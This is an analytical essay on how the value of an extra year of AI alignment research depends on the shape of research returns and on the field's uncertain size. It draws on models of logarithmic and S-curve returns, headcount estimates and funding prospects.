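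The post makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation. This exception may apply to alignment. One commenter on the post quoted Rob Bensinger as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Anyone who agrees should put alignment's tractability well below the usual range, at least until someone finds one.

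### Fields with many problems

The returns described so far are logarithmic only in expectation. Once the threshold is known, the curve is a step. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that in a field with many different problems, actual results should also grow roughly with the logarithm of effort.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. The four groups then take about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years in total. If people solve the easiest problems first, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same benefit.

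For returns to be logarithmic in this way, the difficulty of problems must vary smoothly over several orders of magnitude, their benefits must not depend systematically on difficulty, and no single discovery can be worth far more than the rest. The order in which people tackle the problems matters less. If they knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. These ratios also vary over several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning gives roughly logarithmic returns over some range.

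Researchers who know nothing about the problems might instead work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The marginal return falls more slowly than under logarithmic returns because effort becomes concentrated on fewer remaining problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, since fields usually have more open questions as they grow.

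A similar result holds if a group can generate many proposals and always recognise the best one. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, another Forum post, points out that for many distributions of quality, the best proposal improves at most logarithmically with the number of proposals. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in proposals adds less than the one before, so returns in this case are slightly worse than logarithmic.

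The argument for a field of many problems applies to alignment if solving each part removes some of the risk. But if success requires solving every part, the hardest one could account for nearly all the difficulty, and solving the easy ones first would add little. The model of a single problem would then fit better.

### Evidence from past research

The argument about fields makes the testable prediction that if effort in a field grows by a steady percentage each year, yearly output should stay level, and output per unit of effort should halve whenever cumulative effort doubles. Cotton-Barratt's *Part 4* (2015) reviews evidence from drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research, among other sources. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt's summary of the whole series, claims only that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation.

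At first sight, drug approvals fit logarithmic returns well. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* gives the rate as a halving every nine years. Logarithmic returns would produce that rate if cumulative spending doubled every nine years. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* says that yearly approvals stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers grew.

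But discoveries becoming harder is only one possible reason for the decline. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell also blames tighter regulation, companies' habit of answering problems with more money and staff, and too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening of compounds. The decline also stopped around 2010, although Scannell notes that newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies now work more on rare diseases. Counting approvals therefore overstates the recovery.

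Experience curves are weaker evidence because their input is cumulative production, which includes much besides research. Each doubling of the total amount of a product ever made typically cuts its unit cost by a similar percentage, so progress measured in percentage cuts is logarithmic in cumulative production.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested a logarithmic law that Nicholas Rescher had proposed in 1978. Publication data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fit the law except in the early phases of each discipline, when output grew more like the square root of effort. Alignment is a young field, so this exception could matter. Under a square-root law, marginal value falls more slowly, and the correction for uncertainty about the field's size is a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.5 for a lognormal range with s = 1.5.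 When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or even increasing.

The best-known economic study of the subject, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, has the same difficulty about what to count. It found that many fields need more and more research to progress at the same rate, and New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* reports similar results from other papers. The study's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. As an OECD review of the study explains, this pace held for half a century while the research effort behind it grew nearly twentyfold.

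Twenty-five doublings multiply the number of transistors by about 33 million. Each unit of chip research achieved almost twenty times less at the end than at the start if we count doublings, but vastly more if we count transistors. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the study, defends counting doublings, arguing that a single discovery typically improves a chip by some percentage. I find this persuasive for chips, but it is a judgment about what a discovery does, and we can't confirm it from the data.

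According to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, research on corn and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, and more than twentyfold on a narrow definition, while yields grew no faster than before. Cotton and wheat are a poorer test of what happens when research effort grows, because effort on those crops stayed roughly constant for long periods.

There are also doubts about the method. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research returns, finds limits both to dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs, as Bloom and colleagues do, and to fitting a regression, as others do. Researchers also have to choose how to measure input, such as by spending or headcount, and output, such as by patents or total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

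Nobody has a comparable series for alignment, where the output that matters is a lower risk of catastrophe. If alignment discoveries work like improvements to chips, each might remove a percentage of the remaining risk. If each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5%, the default in Hazem's calculator, marginal value is proportional to N^−1.07. If it cuts the risk by 10%, marginal value is proportional to N^−1.15. Both are close to the N^−1 of logarithmic returns.

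## Other shapes the returns curve could take

Under logarithmic returns, an extra year is worth most in the smallest field that has any chance of success. But a small field might achieve almost nothing until it reaches some useful size. One formula covers both cases:

f(N) = Nᵏ/(Nᵏ + Mᵏ)

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are (N/M)ᵏ, where M is the total effort that gives an even chance of success and k sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Far below M, doubling the effort roughly doubles the chance of success when k = 1 and quadruples it when k = 2.

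When k = 1, returns diminish from the first researcher-year. When k = 2, the curve is S-shaped, and its slope increases until N reaches M divided by √3. With M at 10,000 researcher-years, the slope peaks at about 5,800, where the chance of success is 25%.

| Total effort N | Chance of success, k = 1 | Value of an extra year, k = 1 | Chance of success, k = 2 | Value of an extra year, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
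| 1,000 | 9% | 83 in a million | 1% | 20 in a million |
| 10,000 | 50% | 25 in a million | 50% | 50 in a million |
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.8 in a million | 99% | 0.2 in a million |

In the three-scenario example, these totals have probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. Each future's share of the expected value of an extra year is then:

| Curve | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Expected value divided by value at the average total |
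|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 61% | 37% | 2% | 5.9 |
| k = 1 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 5.0 |
| k = 2 | 6% | 94% | 0.2% | 8.7 |

Using the average total to value one more researcher-year is a serious mistake on all three curves. At that average, 36,100 researcher-years, the chance of success is already 78% with k = 1 and 93% with k = 2, so another year adds little. But the small field of 1,000 researcher-years accounts for most of the value only on the logarithmic curve. With k = 2 it accounts for hardly any, because a field that small is so far from a solution that another year barely helps.

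The S-shaped result also depends heavily on M. If the problem is easier, with M at 1,000 researcher-years, the small field supplies 98% of the value even with k = 2. If it is harder, with M at 100,000, the small field supplies less than 1% and the large field 56%. On a steep S-curve, the most important future is the one where the field's size is closest to the problem's difficulty, after allowing for how likely each future is.

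In the harder case, using the average total gives an answer about twice as high as it should be. With k = 2, marginal value is convex only where N is greater than M. When M is 100,000, none of the three totals exceeds M, so Jensen's inequality reverses and uncertainty about the field's size lowers the value of an extra year.

### Linear and logarithmic S-curves

A 2014 post by Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to focus on scenarios where AI advances suddenly. In a comment, a reader asked whether that advice depended on how optimistic one was about each scenario, and raised the possibility of an S-curve by linking to a picture of a curve that was steepest in the middle.

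Cotton-Barratt replied that this called for only a modest adjustment. He found none of the arguments about how hard alignment is very robust, so he thought people should allow for a wide range of difficulties. He found the picture plausible if its horizontal axis was logarithmic, but then extra work probably achieves more towards the left of the curve than in the middle. For the curve to have that shape on a linear axis, people would need to understand very well what the problem is and be justifiably confident in that understanding.

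The curves above are symmetrical S-curves on a logarithmic axis, so each doubling of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the curve were symmetrical on a linear axis instead, each additional researcher-year would multiply the odds by the same factor. Suppose the chance of success is still even at 10,000 researcher-years and each extra thousand multiplies the odds by 1.65. The small field then supplies less than 1% of the value, and using the average total understates the value about 70,000-fold.

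Anyone who accepts this linear curve has to be 90% sure that the problem needs between about 4,100 and 15,900 researcher-years, which is a lot to know about an unsolved problem. Even the two earlier curves assume too much knowledge to pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for ignorance, since the chance that the true difficulty falls within one particular tenfold range is 52% on the k = 1 curve and 82% on the k = 2 curve. A curve with k = 0.5 passes, at 28%, and on that curve the small field accounts for 54% of the value.

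Uncertainty about M has a similar effect. Suppose returns follow a k = 2 curve, but M is equally likely to be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. An extra year is worth 173 in a million in the small field, 18 in the middle one and 1.7 in the large one. These values are nearly proportional to 1/N, and the small field's share of the value rises back to 61%. So someone can believe that alignment has a steep threshold and still get roughly logarithmic answers at these three sizes, as long as they have little idea where the threshold is.

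Cotton-Barratt's reply needs qualifying, because the left of a curve that is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis is the best place for extra work only if the curve is also gentle. The k = 2 curve has that S-shape, but an extra year is worth less at 1,000 researcher-years than at 10,000.

Some pessimists think that alignment is at the flat left end of a steep curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this situation in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security. In it, a security expert puts the odds against a badly run project at a million to one. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in odds would have raised it to 47%.

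As the example shows, improving the odds of a hopeless project does little good, but the value of extra work also depends on how much effort the improvement takes. With k = 1, a fivefold improvement in the odds takes five times the total effort, which is 40 more researcher-years for a field that has done 10 and 40,000 more for a field that has done 10,000. The low starting chance and the small amount of extra effort needed then roughly cancel out, so an extra researcher-year is worth about the same anywhere far below M. A pessimist who thinks extra people are useless therefore has to believe both that the chance of success is very low now and that doubling the effort would much more than double it.

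*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes an S-curve in a model of how quickly funders should spend their money. In the model, spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence over AI developers. Together these determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Funders who start with plenty of money do best in the model by spending fast to reach the steep middle of the curve, while those who start with little do best by saving until they can reach it.

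Yet their results show diminishing returns to money. Their objective is the chance of success, discounted for other risks. Raising the funders' starting money from $40 million to $400 million raises that discounted chance by about 1.3 percentage points per $100 million. The gain falls to about 0.5 points per $100 million between $2 billion and $4 billion, and to about 0.1 points between $4 billion and $40 billion.

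One reason is that the model has steeply diminishing returns at an earlier stage, where doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. The model raises spending to the power 0.3, a figure Cook chose after perhaps five minutes' thought, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. If progress in a whole field grew as total effort to the power 0.3, the odds of success would have to rise faster than the cube of progress for extra effort to bring increasing returns. The odds can therefore follow an S-curve in how much researchers know without following one in how many researcher-years they have worked.

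### Set-up costs

The most common argument for a flat left end is that new fields have to spend effort getting started. Šimčikas once saw the near-total neglect of the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes as an advantage. *A cause can be too neglected* lists the drawbacks of such neglect. The first people to take up a cause have no earlier research to build on and no mentors. They probably have to found an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, then persuade donors to care about something unfamiliar. Šimčikas considers these drawbacks a minor argument against new causes, since trying one also shows how promising it is.

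A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* had assessed work on adapting to extreme heat and found no organisations doing it, and so nowhere to donate. Money could create such organisations over time, but the commenter doubted that returns at that stage would be logarithmic.

Set-up work can raise or lower the value of one more researcher. Suppose the first 500 researcher-years in the three-scenario example go into set-up, and returns are logarithmic in the remaining effort. The small field then has 500 useful years instead of 1,000, so one more useful year is worth twice as much there, and the overall expected value rises by 63%. If set-up takes 2,000 researcher-years, the small field never finishes it, so an extra year is worth nothing in that future and the overall expected value falls by about half.

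Alignment already has more than a thousand people, along with established organisations and training programmes, so much of the set-up work on Šimčikas's list is done. A new line of research within the field may still need its own. One reply to Šimčikas suggested judging a neglected cause by what an investment of the planned size would achieve, since a small investment may all go on set-up while a larger one would get beyond it. A single researcher is a small investment, which is a reason to join a group that is already set up, or to start a new line of research only when others are likely to follow.

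### Teams and shared infrastructure

Returns can also increase because people are more productive together. *Concave and convex altruism* gives several reasons for this: members of a larger group can specialise, networks become more useful as they grow, and some projects are worth little until they are complete. The essay compares such a project to mining a gold deposit deep underground, where the early digging produces almost nothing, the next stage produces a lot, and the remaining gold gets harder and harder to reach.

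Donny Feng says in an EA Forum article that returns in most real-life cases, such as solar energy, follow an S-curve, with an initial lag, then growth, then maturity. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* makes the weaker claim that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than among firms competing in a market.

I think the weaker claim is easier to defend. Solar deployment involves manufacturing and installing panels on a huge scale, and experience makes each one cheaper. Alignment researchers have to find something out, and nobody knows how much work that will take.

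Carl Shulman, replying to the essay, similarly doubted that the overall returns to effective altruist spending curve upwards, because an opportunity would need many special properties to have that effect. Uncertainty about how much such opportunities cost also makes expected returns diminish again. This is the same smoothing that turned three steep S-curves into something close to a logarithm.

Increasing returns within a team also don't imply increasing returns for a field. Suppose a team of five achieves ten times as much as one person working alone. The fifth member of such a team is very valuable. But in a field of 2,000 people who already work in teams of five, five newcomers add one team to the existing 400.

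The need for teams matters more for where a newcomer works. The essay describes ten people choosing among ten identical projects, each of which can succeed only if most of the ten join it. They have no preference among the projects, but they will all achieve little if they spread out. A newcomer who brings a team up to the size it needs may add more than f'(N), while one who works alone on a problem that needs five people may add almost nothing.

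### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team of skilled researchers four times larger doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He observed that new entrants with real vision almost always set off in a new direction. He named five people with their own research programmes, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, and saw hardly any sign that they sped up each other's work. Support staff and like-minded colleagues might double such a person's speed, but Soares had tried and failed to get several research leaders to work in one direction.

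He illustrated the worry with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every visionary's approach succeeds but takes 30 years. Adding visionaries in this model can't bring a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one started. He added that real paths differ in length, so newcomers do shorten the expected wait, though perhaps not by much.

Several replies disputed the assumption that each approach takes a fixed 30 years to pay off. One proposed that each approach might instead have the same chance of paying off in any year, with an average wait of 30 years. With n independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is then 30/n years, the same as if everyone had worked together on one project. If the deadline is ten years away, nobody succeeds under fixed times however many people join, but under random times one visionary has a 28% chance of success, two have 49% and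 four have 74%.

Researchers can be valuable without speeding each other up, because each one is another chance of finding an approach that works. One commenter thought that most current alignment directions probably lead nowhere, but that nobody can tell which until someone has checked. Another argued that failed attempts help later researchers, who can read about dead ends instead of exploring them.

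Some of the reasons alignment researchers don't build more on each other's work may be temporary. One reply attributed this mostly to the nature of the subject, but partly to the culture of the online community where much early alignment work appeared, which rewarded people for inventing their own frameworks. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published. To the extent that the cause is cultural, a field with different incentives could get more from each extra researcher.

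Soares's argument also gives little weight to incremental work, which he thought unlikely to change the overall situation. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* shared the concern that current methods may break down with more capable systems, and favoured more work on methods that would keep working, but thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. If the commenter is right, five theorists are a poor sample for judging how a field of a thousand people works.

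I think the strongest part of Soares's argument concerns time. If any approach needs at least ten years of work in sequence, someone who starts a new one five years before the deadline adds nothing, however few other people there are. The value of an extra year then depends on when the work happens as well as on the total N. This lowers the value of late newcomers who start from scratch and raises the value of people who start early or can extend work already under way. Cook and Corlouer include a related effect, in which existing research makes further research either easier or harder, but they were so unsure of its direction that they set the effect to zero.

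### Large differences in ability

The researcher-year measures the work of a researcher of typical ability, but a few people may produce far more than everyone else. Suppose one researcher in a hundred does as much as a hundred typical ones. Newcomers then do, on average, about twice as much as a typical researcher. Someone who can't predict their own ability should use that average, which about doubles the value of joining, even though they have a 99% chance of being typical.

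Unequal ability also makes it harder to predict how much work a small field will do. A field of 100 such people produces as much on average as 199 typical researchers, but there is a 37% chance that it contains no exceptional ones. Under logarithmic returns, this uncertainty makes one more typical researcher worth 26% more than in a field certain to produce the average output. With 1,000 people the difference is about 2%, because the proportion of exceptional people in a large field tends to be closer to the expected one.

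These calculations assume that ability is unrelated to when people join. *Against neglectedness* points out that the usual argument for diminishing returns assumes that each new recruit is as competent as earlier ones. If the most able people join first, later recruits do less than the average member, and the value of a newcomer falls faster than 1/N as headcount grows. If growth attracts able people who would have ignored a small field, the value falls more slowly and might even rise.

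How much ability varies is an open question. A commenter on the hundredfold-tractability post thought it would be surprising if people's fit for one job compared with another varied by more than a factor of 100. A hundredfold gap between two people in alignment research would be weak evidence of such variation, because the better researcher might be nearly as far ahead in other fields. The commenter asked for evidence in either direction.

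### Returns that diminish more slowly

The value of an extra year may also fall steadily as the field grows, but more slowly than 1/N. Economists call returns isoelastic if marginal value is proportional to N^(−η), where η (eta) is 1 for logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this pattern from the range of opportunities available to a funder:

- Suppose the quality of opportunities, measured as benefit per dollar, follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good opportunities are rare but not vanishingly so. The share of available spending with a quality above x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means more exceptional opportunities.
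- If funders take the best opportunities first, the total they have spent by the time quality falls to x is also proportional to x^(−α).
- Turning this around, the quality of the next opportunity is proportional to total spending to the power −1/α, so η = 1/α.

According to the post, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell, but later described its default assumption for grants as logarithmic. With η at 0.375, a tenfold larger field divides the value of an extra unit of effort by only 2.4, rather than by 10 as under logarithmic returns. In the three-scenario example, the small field's share of the value falls from 61% to 25%, and the expected value is 1.6 times the value at the average total. People who expect a crowded field would then have much less reason to look elsewhere.

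There are good reasons not to apply 0.375 to alignment. GiveWell mostly recommends programmes that can expand something already known to work, such as distributing medicines. Commenting on the post, Cotton-Barratt thought a Pareto distribution was reasonable when there are very many ways to do a little good. He still preferred his own model, which has logarithmic returns, for describing how hard it is to find important research breakthroughs. He added that funding research might be closer to the Pareto case, because a funder who advertises can find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

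An η below 1 also can't describe a probability of success if the field keeps growing, because total benefit would grow without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. Another commenter pointed out that if η is 1 or more and nobody has done anything yet, the first opportunity would have to be infinitely good. Both problems are reasons to trust such formulas only over a limited range of field sizes.

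The 2025 forum post on returns to reasoning also considers a different way to beat the logarithm. Its logarithmic limit on the best of n proposals holds for any distribution of quality X where the average of e^(tX) is finite for some positive t. The proof takes three steps:

- By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the expected best quality is no more than the average of e^(t × best quality).
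- The best of n proposals is one of the n, so that average is no more than n times the average of e^(tX).
- Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected best quality is at most (ln n)/t plus a constant.

This limit does not apply to heavy-tailed distributions, because the average of e^(tX) is infinite for them. If quality follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the best of n proposals improves roughly as the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of proposals makes the best one about twice as good. With α only slightly above 1, the best proposal improves almost in proportion to n. A commenter on Soares's argument simulated a heavy-tailed case and found roughly this.

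For α = 2, the value of one more proposal falls as 1/√n. If the value of a researcher-year fell the same way, the small field would account for 31% of the expected value in the three-scenario example, and the correction for using the average total would shrink from 5.9 to 1.9. A newcomer's value would fall proportionally much less as the field grew than it would under logarithmic returns.

But the argument in the 2025 post works only if people can tell the best proposals from the rest in advance. In alignment, where success may be hard to recognise, the field could generate an excellent proposal and fail to choose it. If people chose at random, a thousand proposals would give no better result on average than one. In that situation, a newcomer who improves the field's ability to test proposals may be worth more than one who adds another proposal.

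## How large the field is and how large it could become

Valuing an extra year of work requires assigning probabilities to different future sizes of the field, whichever returns curve is right. The evidence for these probabilities starts with the number of people in the field today.

### Counting people

The total of about 1,100 people that Hazem cites matches the second of Stephen McAleese's two estimates of the field's size. His 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work, such as policy and governance. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 and 500.

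McAleese lists organisations and estimates each one's full-time safety staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. He calls each final number an intuitive guess. He then assumes that every organisation has had its current staff since its founding, and fits a curve to the yearly totals. On this curve, technical headcount has grown 21% a year since 2010.

The staffing assumption overstates the size of the early field. For example, Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers on the list, so the model gives it 30 in 2010, when the company was new. Growth has therefore probably been faster than 21%. McAleese's 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, and he recalls in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that its growth rate was 28%. His two totals, 400 and 1,100, imply growth of 40% a year, but some of that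 increase comes from organisations he had missed the first time. One reader noticed that McAleese always revises past years upwards, and calculated that the true size of the field might be 50–100% above his latest figure.

In spring 2026, people in the field were still asking for a reliable count for that year. Another year of 21% growth would bring the technical total to about 730. Some 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, many more than that growth would add. Most are junior, and organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise them.

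Governments employ a modest share of the total. McAleese lists about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 of whom make up the largest technical team he found. He also lists 50 people at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates vary most for AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. One tally of company teams lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, whereas McAleese counted 15 technical staff and 10 in governance. The larger figure may include people who filter harmful content or write usage policies, while McAleese tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

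Anthropic could substantially increase the total by itself. McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers there in 2025, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now has more than 5,000 employees. If one in ten of them did alignment research, Anthropic would have nearly as many alignment researchers as McAleese counted worldwide.

Staff at two organisations on the list corrected their own entries, one upward and one downward. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical people there, where McAleese had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

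Counts also differ because people quote them for things they don't measure. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* reports that 2,000 to 3,500 people do AI safety research full-time. An automated check on the site found that the source for this figure describes a few thousand people working on major AI risks in general, not all of them on AI systems that seek power.

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* slightly adjusted the categories in McAleese's 2022 list and gave an earlier estimate of 110 to 552 technical workers (90% range). A lognormal distribution with that range has s = 0.49, so uncertainty about the present headcount alone would make an extra year worth about 1.3 times its value at the mean headcount.

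A headcount can also overstate how many researcher-years of work the field does. If half of the 600 were beginners who each did half a researcher-year of work a year, and the others each did a full one, the field would do 450 researcher-years of work a year. Rapid growth widens this gap by raising the share of beginners.

### Academic machine learning

McAleese suspects that safety research has grown faster in universities than in the organisations he tracks. Conference papers support this. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences. Safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). A headcount growing 21% a year would have risen 2.6-fold over the same period.

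The field's growth rate depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and leaves out general robustness and explanation methods for narrower ones. *Brainrot* (2026) searched titles and abstracts at leading AI conferences for keywords, and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Silva's yearly figures imply at most 126 papers in 2022. Safety research therefore grew at least tenfold over those three years under the narrow definition, but a little more than threefold under the broad one. Some of the growth under the narrow definition may come from researchers who moved from neighbouring topics or began describing similar work as safety.

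Estimating research effort from the number of papers requires guessing how much work each paper took. If a paper takes one researcher-year and half of the 2025 papers came from people McAleese had already counted, academics added about 640 researcher-years that year, roughly doubling the technical field.

How much of this work bears on alignment is a separate matter. Silva sorts the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic, which makes it possible to see how different views of the problem change the total:

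| What counts as relevant | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 100% |
| Interpretability, plus the topics in the next row | 948 | 43% |
| Oversight of more capable systems, monitoring, scheming and deception, deliberately misaligned test models, control, and theory of agents | 187 | 9% |

The first row is the relevant one for someone who thinks that red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and current alignment training will carry over to more capable systems. The figure in the last row is about a twelfth as large, and it suits someone who expects those methods to fail and doubts that interpretability will mature in time. Only two papers were mainly about control (methods for using a model safely even if it is misaligned). But Silva notes that the safety community developed mainly outside universities, so conferences may miss much of the work on such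 topics.

### Money from AI company shares

Growth could speed up if much more money reaches the field. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways in which those shares may fund charity:

- Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not announced when the fund will start giving money away.
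- Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching stock from the company, both at $95 a share.
- The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price. These pledges are not legally binding.

The fund and the employee scheme together were worth about $144 billion at the 23 November price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

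Nobody knows how much of the money donated by Anthropic employees will go to alignment. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says some of it is likely to go to political campaigns and to global health charities, such as those that hand out bed nets. Some safety groups will also turn donations down. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives because it evaluates those companies' models.

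Even a small share of the $144 billion would be large for this field. Assuming a researcher-year costs $300,000, about 1% of that sum ($1.5 billion) would pay for 5,000 researcher-years, or more than eight years of work by a field of 600. But the field also needs people who can choose projects and run them. Only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worked on AI safety in spring 2026, and in *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, publicly appeals for founders to start ambitious safety projects.

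Funding also depends on AI companies staying valuable. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety funding to two IPOs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied that they had seen an AI model estimate 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's existing big donors are also heavily exposed to AI. Another person replied that this might matter less than it seems, because funding would be worth much less if AI crashed.

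### From headcount to total effort

The field's total effort is the sum of the work done each year. A field of 600 people growing 21% a year does 600 researcher-years of work in the first year, 726 in the second and about 880 in the third. That adds up to about 2,200 over three years, and the total over 15 years is about 47,000. In general, H people growing at a rate g do H((1 + g)ᵗ − 1)/g researcher-years of work in t years. Even someone who was sure of the headcount and the growth rate would have estimates of future work that differed by a factor of about twenty if they thought the deadline could be 3 or 15 years away.

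Total effort, N, includes past work, which narrows the range. If technical headcount grew 21% a year to reach 600 in 2025, the field did about 2,700 researcher-years of work from 2010 to 2024. McAleese's early figures are too high, so 2,500 is a reasonable round number. N is then about 4,700 if the deadline is 3 years away and 49,500 if it is 15 years away, a tenfold range.

The following distribution adds uncertainty about growth and relevance. Each assumption is an illustration, and readers can replace it with their own:

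- **Deadline:** The world needs a solution 3, 8 or 15 years after the 2025 count.
- **Growth:** Technical headcount grows 10%, 21% or 40% a year. The middle figure is McAleese's, and the highest comes from comparing his two totals.
- **Relevance and coverage:** Relevant effort is 0.3, 1 or 3 times what the headcount implies. It is 0.3 times if most of the work on the list misses the real problem, and 3 times if academics and uncounted company staff do twice as much relevant work as everyone on the list.
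- **Probabilities:** The three values of each input are equally likely, and the inputs are independent.
- **Human work only:** The totals leave out research by AI systems, which could exceed all of it.

Before the adjustment for relevance and coverage, total effort in researcher-years is:

| Years to deadline | 10% growth | 21% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,500 | 4,700 | 5,100 |
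| 8 | 9,400 | 12,800 | 23,100 |
| 15 | 21,600 | 49,500 | 234,400 |

Multiplying each of these by 0.3, 1 and 3 gives 27 equally likely totals, from about 1,300 to 700,000. The median is about 14,000, close to the 15,000 in Hazem's calculator. The mean is about 58,000 and the harmonic mean about 6,200. Under logarithmic returns, the expected value of an extra relevant year depends on the harmonic mean, so it is about nine times what it would be if the total were 58,000, and 2.4 times what it would be if the total were Hazem's 15,000.

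### Which inputs matter most

The table below compares the lowest and highest settings of each input, averaging over the other two:

| Input | Change in average field size | Change in value of an extra relevant year |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, 3 or 15 years | 21-fold | 9-fold |
| Relevance and coverage, 0.3 or 3 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Growth, 10% or 40% a year | 7-fold | 1.5-fold |

Growth matters so little because about two-thirds of the value comes from futures with a deadline in three years, when even 40% growth has little time to compound. As in the three-scenario example, the chance of a very large field also barely affects the value of an extra year. McAleese mentions the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 workers, as one extreme of how large a technical project can be. A 5% chance that alignment gets that many researchers for three years would double the average field size but lower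 the value of an extra year by only about 5%. The chance of a short deadline matters much more. Cutting it from a third to a tenth, and splitting the remaining probability equally between deadlines of 8 and 15 years, lowers the value by 36%.

The relevance figure may apply to the newcomer as well. If only 30% of alignment work is relevant to the problem, then N is 30% as large, but a typical newcomer's year also produces only 0.3 relevant years. Under logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel. Low relevance therefore raises the value of another year only for someone who can tell better than the rest of the field which work will matter. Uncounted researchers, by contrast, add to N without making the newcomer's work more useful. If the 0.3 setting applies to newcomers and the 3 setting reflects uncounted people, a typical newcomer's year is worth half as much as a year of work known to be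 relevant.

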